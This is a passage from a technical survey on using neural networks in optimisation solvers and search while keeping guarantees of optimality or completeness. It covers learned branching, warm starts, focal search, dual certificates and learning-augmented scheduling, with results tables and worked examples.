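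Gasse, Chételat and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Combinatorial Optimization with Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, used behaviour cloning to train a graph network to copy strong branching's choices of variable. They recorded 100,000 decisions for each type of problem. One type was set covering, such as choosing the cheapest set of depots that together serve every town. On new set covering problems of the training size, the network picked the variable that strong branching scored highest in 65.5% of cases. On problems with four times as many constraints, the solver SCIP finished 70 of 100 runs within an hour using the network, 65 using its default rule and none using strong branching.

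Each of those 70 answers came with a proof of optimality, even though the network often disagreed with the rule it copied.

However, the network did worse than SCIP's default rule on the largest independent-set problems, solving 29 runs while the default rule solved 42. The aim in these problems is to choose as many points of a graph as possible without choosing two that are linked.

Strang, Alès and colleagues (2025), in *Planning in Branch-and-Bound*, included a rule that picks a fractional variable at random, which shows roughly how long solving would take with a useless network. The table gives average solving times in seconds on problems larger than those used in training, with a one-hour limit. In the auction problems, the solver picks the most valuable set of compatible bids, and in the knapsack problems, it packs items into several bags.

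| Branching rule | Set covering | Auctions | Independent set | Knapsack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 842 | 749 | 2,102 | 70.6 |
| Strong branching | 398 | 255 | 2,172 | 12.5 |
| SCIP's default | 48.4 | 14.8 | 90.0 | 22.1 |
| Network imitating strong branching | 23.1 | 9.4 | 38.6 | 43.5 |
| Network trained by reinforcement learning | 46.2 | 9.1 | 41.1 | 51.2 |

On set covering, choosing at random took 36 times as long as using the imitating network. On the knapsack problems, both networks were slower than SCIP's default, but using either one would not have lost any guarantee.

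Strang and colleagues trained their own network by reinforcement learning. On independent-set problems of the training size, it agreed with strong branching on 39% of decisions, compared with 45% for the imitating network. It was still about 10% faster on average over the four problem types at that size, so a fast search does not require close imitation of strong branching.

A simpler model may also be better than a more accurate one. In *Speeding Up Mixed-Integer Programming Solvers with Sparse Learning for Branching*, Bayramoğlu, Nemhauser and Sahinidis (2026) replaced the graph network with a weighted sum of features and products of features. These models had less than 4% as many parameters. On small set-covering problems, they matched strong branching's first choice in about 57% of cases, compared with 62% for the graph network. The next table shows how many of 100 large problems were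 solved within an hour, and the average time in seconds.

| Branching rule | Set covering: solved | Time | Independent set: solved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP's default | 65 | 1,281 | 41 | 1,173 |
| Strong branching | 0 | 3,600 | 0 | 3,600 |
| Graph network on an ordinary processor | 19 | 3,250 | 20 | 1,982 |
| Graph network on a graphics processor | 63 | 1,515 | 20 | 1,818 |
| Small model trained on small problems | 69 | 1,196 | 34 | 974 |
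| Small model trained on large problems | 67 | 1,205 | 40 | 500 |

The graph network makes the same choices on either processor, so the drop from 63 to 19 comes entirely from its running time. The small models run on an ordinary processor. For set covering, the version trained on large problems needed data from only about six of them, because each supplies thousands of candidate variables to learn from.

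Gasse and colleagues' graph network beat SCIP on large set-covering problems but narrowly lost in the later test, even with a graphics processor. The later test used a newer version of SCIP and different hardware. All three studies switched off some of SCIP's features, including restarts and adding extra constraints after the first step, so the gains may differ in normal use.

Keeping the proof limits the speedup. On large problems of the four types that Bayramoğlu and colleagues tested, their size-matched models were 1.06 to 2.3 times as fast as SCIP's default. Many of the distilled controllers in earlier sections didn't have to produce a proof, so they were tens or hundreds of times faster than their solvers.

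### How small errors can make the search explode

Accurate imitation does not guarantee a short search. In *Theoretical Challenges in Learning for Branch-and-Cut*, Cheng and Basu (2026) constructed problems that strong branching solves in at most 2n + 1 steps. They also constructed a policy that needs at least 2^(n+1) − 1 steps on the same problems, even though its scores are arbitrarily close to those of strong branching at every step of either search. For n = 30, strong branching needs at most 61 steps and the policy needs more than two billion. A tiny error can reverse the order of two variables with almost equal scores, and on these problems that happens repeatedly.

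In another of their constructions, a policy differs from strong branching at only k of the steps that strong branching takes, but its search is longer by a factor that grows exponentially with k. With 20 differences, the factor is roughly 150,000. Imitation accuracy is usually measured on states the expert visited, where this policy would make only those 20 errors.

Solvers also speed up the search by adding cuts, which are extra constraints that no legal answer breaks. Suppose a planner wants to accept as many of three jobs as possible, but any two of them conflict. The relaxed problem allows the planner to accept half of each job, for a total of 1.5, without breaking any pairwise limit. The cut "accept at most 1 of these three jobs" rules out this solution. With 30 separate groups of this kind and a cut for each, the solver finishes at the first step. If the limit in every cut is 1.01 instead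 of 1, Cheng and Basu's theorem implies that even the best possible branching needs more than two billion steps.

Both versions of the cut are valid, so a network can safely choose between them. A network that writes its own cuts, however, could write an invalid one. If it set the limit at 0.99, the solver would reject every plan that accepts a job from that group, and would then wrongly certify a worse plan as optimal.

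Cheng and Basu stress that these are worst cases and don't contradict the good results on ordinary problems. In practice, this means judging a branching network by the length of the search it produces, including on problems where its scores are nearly tied.

### Fixing variables by prediction

Some methods use a network to fix the values of many variables and leave the solver to optimise the rest. This can make a large problem much smaller, but the solver's proof then covers only the smaller problem. For example, if the network puts the 3-hour job first, the solver correctly proves that 20 is the lowest possible sum among schedules that start with that job, but the lowest sum among all schedules is 19.

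Completeness can disappear in the same way. If the 3-hour job has a deadline at hour 4 and the network puts the 2-hour job first, the solver reports that no legal schedule exists, although one does. Even an accurate network is likely to make a mistake when it fixes many variables. If each prediction is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, 100 predictions are all right only 37% of the time. Some errors are harmless, because a problem can have several optimal answers.

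Engineers can recover the guarantee by treating the predictions as one branch of the search. The solver first searches the part where all the predictions hold, then the part where at least one is wrong. If it stops after the first part, its answer is feasible but not proven optimal for the original problem.

A network may also predict the problem's data, such as tomorrow's orders, before the solver plans. Gawas and colleagues contrast this with networks that output the decision directly. The solver's answer is optimal for the predicted orders, but its cost for the real ones depends on the size of the prediction error. They note that errors in the predicted constraints can make the answer infeasible. For example, a truck with room for 10 units can carry predicted orders of 6 and 4, but not real orders of 6 and 5.

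### Warm starts

In a warm start, the network supplies a first guess and the solver improves it until it passes the solver's own stopping test. For convex problems, such as linear MPC, the final answer is optimal whatever the guess. For nonlinear MPC, the guess can determine which local optimum the solver finds, even though the solver applies the same stopping test.

In *Large Scale Model Predictive Control with Neural Networks and Primal Active Sets*, Steven Chen and colleagues started an MPC solver from a network's plan, which halved the computing time compared with the best alternative they tested. The solver keeps the plan within the limits while improving it, so it also preserves recursive feasibility and stability.

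A warm start can also increase the total solving time, because the network takes time to run. In the voltage-tracking example from the section on sampling, the network took about three quarters as long as the solver, so a warm start from it would have to cut the solver's time by more than that to save any time overall. Interior-point solvers, which approach the answer from well inside the limits, can also make slow progress from a guess that lies almost on a limit, even if the guess is close to optimal.

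In branch and bound, a good first answer lets the solver discard parts of the search sooner, but the solver must still prove optimality even if that answer is the best one. On the larger set-covering problems of Strang and colleagues, the imitating network's search found the best answer after about a quarter of its steps and spent the rest proving it optimal. On the knapsack problems, the search found the best answer only near the end, so a good first answer could save more there. In Cheng and Basu's constructions, the searches remain huge even if the solver starts with the optimal value.

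### Focal search

Planning a route or solving a puzzle often takes too long if the answer must be optimal. Focal search lets a policy guide the planner while keeping the cost within a chosen factor w of the optimum. It keeps the same list of scored states as A* and repeats the following steps:

1. Find the lowest score on the list. The optimal cost can't be below it.
2. Mark every state whose score is at most w times this lowest score.
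3. Let the policy choose one of the marked states. If it is the goal, stop. Otherwise, add its neighbours to the list.

If the lowest score is 40 and w is 1.5, the policy may choose any state with a score of up to 60. A plan found this way therefore costs at most 60, while the optimal plan costs at least 40. This holds for any policy, provided that the estimate of the remaining cost is never too high, as in A*. Learned estimates generally don't meet this condition.

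Araneda, Greco and Baier (2021), in *Exploiting Learned Policies in Focal Search*, point out that a policy that picks an optimal move 95% of the time has only about an 8% chance (0.95^50) of completing an optimal 50-move plan by itself. They trained a network on 1.5 million examples from the 15-puzzle, a game of sliding numbered tiles into order, and it picked an optimal move 87.5% of the time. Their best method prioritizes paths that have departed least often from the network's first choice.

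With w = 2, this method examined about a tenth as many states as weighted A*, a standard planner with the same guarantee. It still took about a third as long to run, because the network has to run at every step. A method that followed the network's preferred moves wherever possible rarely stayed within a factor of 1.5 of the optimum.

The benefit shrinks as w approaches 1. To prove that a plan is nearly optimal, any such planner has to examine most of the states that might lead to a better plan, and the policy can't remove that work. In experiments on smaller puzzles with artificial policies of known accuracy, Araneda and colleagues found that focal search was worth using when the policy was right at least 80% of the time.

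### Subgoals and single moves

Another way to shorten a search is to plan in larger steps. In Sokoban, a network might generate positions several moves ahead, such as one with a box already in the next corridor. If the network never generates a position that the solution requires, the search can't find the solution even with unlimited time. To prevent this, Kujanpää, Pajarinen and Ilin (2023), in *Hybrid Search for Efficient Planning with Completeness Guarantees*, added every legal single move to the search. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved with a limit of 200 examined states and with no limit.

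| Search | Sokoban, 200 states | Sokoban, no limit | Tile puzzle, 200 states | Tile puzzle, no limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single moves only | 16.2% | 100% | 0.0% | 100% |
| Subgoals only | 91.6% | 97.9% | 86.3% | 95.0% |
| Both | 93.1% | 100% | 93.8% | 100% |

Adding single moves also reduced the average number of states examined from 109 to 96 on the tile puzzles that subgoals alone could solve.

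The difference was larger after distribution shift. Kujanpää and colleagues changed Box-World, a puzzle about opening coloured locks, by adding another misleading key and longer dead ends. The search that used only subgoals then solved about 66% of the puzzles, down from more than 99%, while the combined search still solved all of them.

Completeness does not limit the search time. The method gives single moves a share ε of the search effort and subgoals the rest. If the subgoals never help and the solution needs N single moves, the worst-case bound on the search grows in proportion to 1/ε^N. With ε = 0.001 and three such moves, this factor is a billion. The method performed best with small values of ε on familiar puzzles, but larger values seemed better on the changed ones.

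The guarantee also requires the search to use the puzzle's true rules. If a second network predicts the result of each move, a wrong prediction can make the search miss the only solution. The search is designed to examine few states rather than to find a short plan, so its plans are not proven optimal.

### Guidance for many robots

Conflict-based search, a planner for groups of robots, can resolve the case of the two robots that kept meeting in a corridor. It first finds the shortest route for each robot alone. If two routes collide, it creates two versions of the problem, one that forbids the first robot from being in that place at that time and one that forbids the second. Every collision-free plan satisfies at least one of these restrictions, so the split never rules out a solution. The planner always continues with the version that has the lowest total cost, so the first collision-free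 plan it finds is optimal.

When several pairs of routes collide, the planner has to choose which collision to resolve first. Good choices can greatly shorten the search, but finding them takes time. In 2021 Huang, Koenig and Dilkina trained a model to imitate a slow rule for making this choice, and their planner solved more problems within the time limit. The result is still optimal because the planner, which splits the problem into two versions at each collision, can resolve the collisions in any order. If a network instead chose which of the two versions to discard, the planner could lose both optimality and completeness.

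A network can also choose which version to explore next, as in focal search, but the resulting plan may then cost up to w times the optimum. None of these methods is guaranteed to detect that a problem has no solution. Standard conflict-based search may run forever on such a problem, so it needs a separate test for whether a solution exists.

### Certificates from a second network

The guarantees described so far depend on how the search runs, but a certificate can establish the quality of a finished answer regardless of how it was found. If a feasible plan costs 103 and a valid lower bound is 100, the plan is at most 3% above the optimum. A second network can supply the lower bound by predicting a dual solution, which assigns a weight to each constraint.

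For example, a city needs 100 megawatts for one hour. Station A can supply up to 60 megawatts at €10 each, and station B up to 80 at €20 each. Choose any price p for a megawatt. A plan that supplies exactly 100 megawatts costs 100p minus the stations' total profit at that price. Since neither station can earn more than its capacity allows, the cost is at least

100p − 60 max(0, p − 10) − 80 max(0, p − 20)

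The bound is valid for every price p, so even a badly trained network can't produce a false one. The best price is 20, which gives a bound of €1,400, equal to the optimal cost. Suppose the first network proposes 58 megawatts from A and 42 from B, at a cost of €1,420. If the second network predicts a price of 19, the bound is €1,360 and the certificate shows that the plan is at most 4.4% too expensive, while the true gap is 1.4%. With a price of 25, the bound falls to €1,200 and the certified gap grows to 18%.

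Zhang, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli applied this idea to MPC with linear models in *Near-Optimal Rapid MPC Using Neural Networks*. One network predicts the plan and another predicts a dual solution. At each step, the controller checks that the plan satisfies the constraints and that its objective value is close enough to the dual bound. If either check fails, a backup controller takes over. An error in the dual network can therefore cause an unnecessary fallback but can't make a poor plan pass. They also use random samples to bound how often the backup is needed, but this bound, unlike the checks, depends on the sampled distribution.

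Real power grids are harder to optimize because the physics of alternating current makes the set of feasible plans non-convex. In 2023, Qiu, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck trained networks to produce dual solutions for a convex relaxation of this problem. A built-in correction makes every output a valid dual solution, so the resulting bound on the optimal value always holds for the original problem too.

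The relaxation limits how tight such a certificate can be. For the three conflicting jobs, the relaxed problem without the cut accepts 1.5 jobs, while the best real plan accepts one, so even a perfect dual prediction can't prove that one job is the maximum. Hard problems probably lack short proofs of optimality in general, so some gap will often remain unless branch and bound closes it.

### Algorithms with a bound for any prediction

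Some decisions depend on facts that nobody knows yet, so no solver can guarantee the optimum. An algorithm can still use a network's prediction and limit the damage if the prediction is wrong. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024; first appeared in 2018) uses "consistency" for the guarantee when predictions are perfect and "robustness" for the guarantee when predictions are arbitrary.

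Suppose a firm can rent a server for €1 a day or buy one for €100, and a network predicts how many days the firm will need it. If the firm trusts a forecast of less than 100 days and keeps renting, a project that lasts 10,000 days costs €10,000 instead of €100. With one setting of Kumar and colleagues' rule, the firm buys on day 50 if the forecast is at least 100 days and on day 200 otherwise. It never pays more than three times the lowest possible cost, and pays at most 1.5 times that cost if the forecast is right. Without forecasts, the best deterministic rule is to buy on day 100, which guarantees that the firm pays at most twice the lowest possible cost.

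The same idea works for scheduling jobs of unknown length on one machine that can pause and resume them. Giving every unfinished job an equal share of the machine keeps the sum of finishing times within a factor of 2 − 2/(n + 1) of the optimum for n jobs, which is 1.5 for three jobs. *Optimal Robustness-Consistency Trade-offs for Learning-Augmented Online Algorithms* (2020) restates the earlier result that no deterministic rule without predictions can guarantee a smaller factor.

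Kumar and colleagues give a share λ of the machine to the unfinished job with the shortest predicted length, and divide the rest equally among all unfinished jobs. The part that follows the predictions works like a machine running at speed λ, so each job takes at most 1/λ times as long as if it had the whole machine in that order. The equal shares work like a machine at speed 1 − λ. The sum of finishing times is therefore within a factor of

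min{ (1/λ)(1 + 2η/n), 2/(1 − λ) }

of the optimum, where η is the total error in the predicted lengths, measured in units of the shortest job.

With λ = 0.8, the factor is 1.25 for perfect predictions and never exceeds 10. For 100 jobs, the first bound is below 2 when the total error is less than 30 units. With λ = 0.5, the two factors are 2 and 4, so these bounds don't justify using the predictions.

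Suppose the jobs take 2, 3 and 1,000 hours, and the network wrongly predicts that the longest is the shortest. Running the jobs in the predicted order could give finishing times of 1,000, 1,002 and 1,005, which sum to 3,007, while the optimal sum is 1,012. With λ = 0.8, the two short jobs get enough machine time to finish at hours 30 and 40, and the sum is 1,075.

Later work has greatly improved the trade-off. Li, Christianson and Li (2026), in *Near-Optimal Consistency–Robustness Bounds for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling*, restate the 2018 result more tightly: a factor of 1 + δ for perfect predictions comes with a factor of 2 + 1/δ for arbitrary ones. If δ is 0.25, the factors are 1.25 and 6. Their own algorithm reduces the second factor to

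1/2 + √(5/4 + 1/δ)

which is about 2.8. They also proved that with many jobs, no deterministic algorithm with the same δ can guarantee less than 1/√δ, or 2 in this case.

Strong bounds for perfect and arbitrary predictions don't ensure good results when predictions are partly accurate. Some algorithms follow the predicted order until one job's length differs from its prediction, then switch to giving all jobs equal shares of processing time. *Permutation Predictions for Non-Clairvoyant Scheduling* (2022) reports an experiment with predictions drawn from earlier samples, in which two algorithms of this kind did no better than equal sharing. Another algorithm, which uses only the predicted order of the jobs, beat equal sharing after a single sample. Li and colleagues also give a version of their algorithm that tolerates small errors but has a slightly higher worst-case factor.
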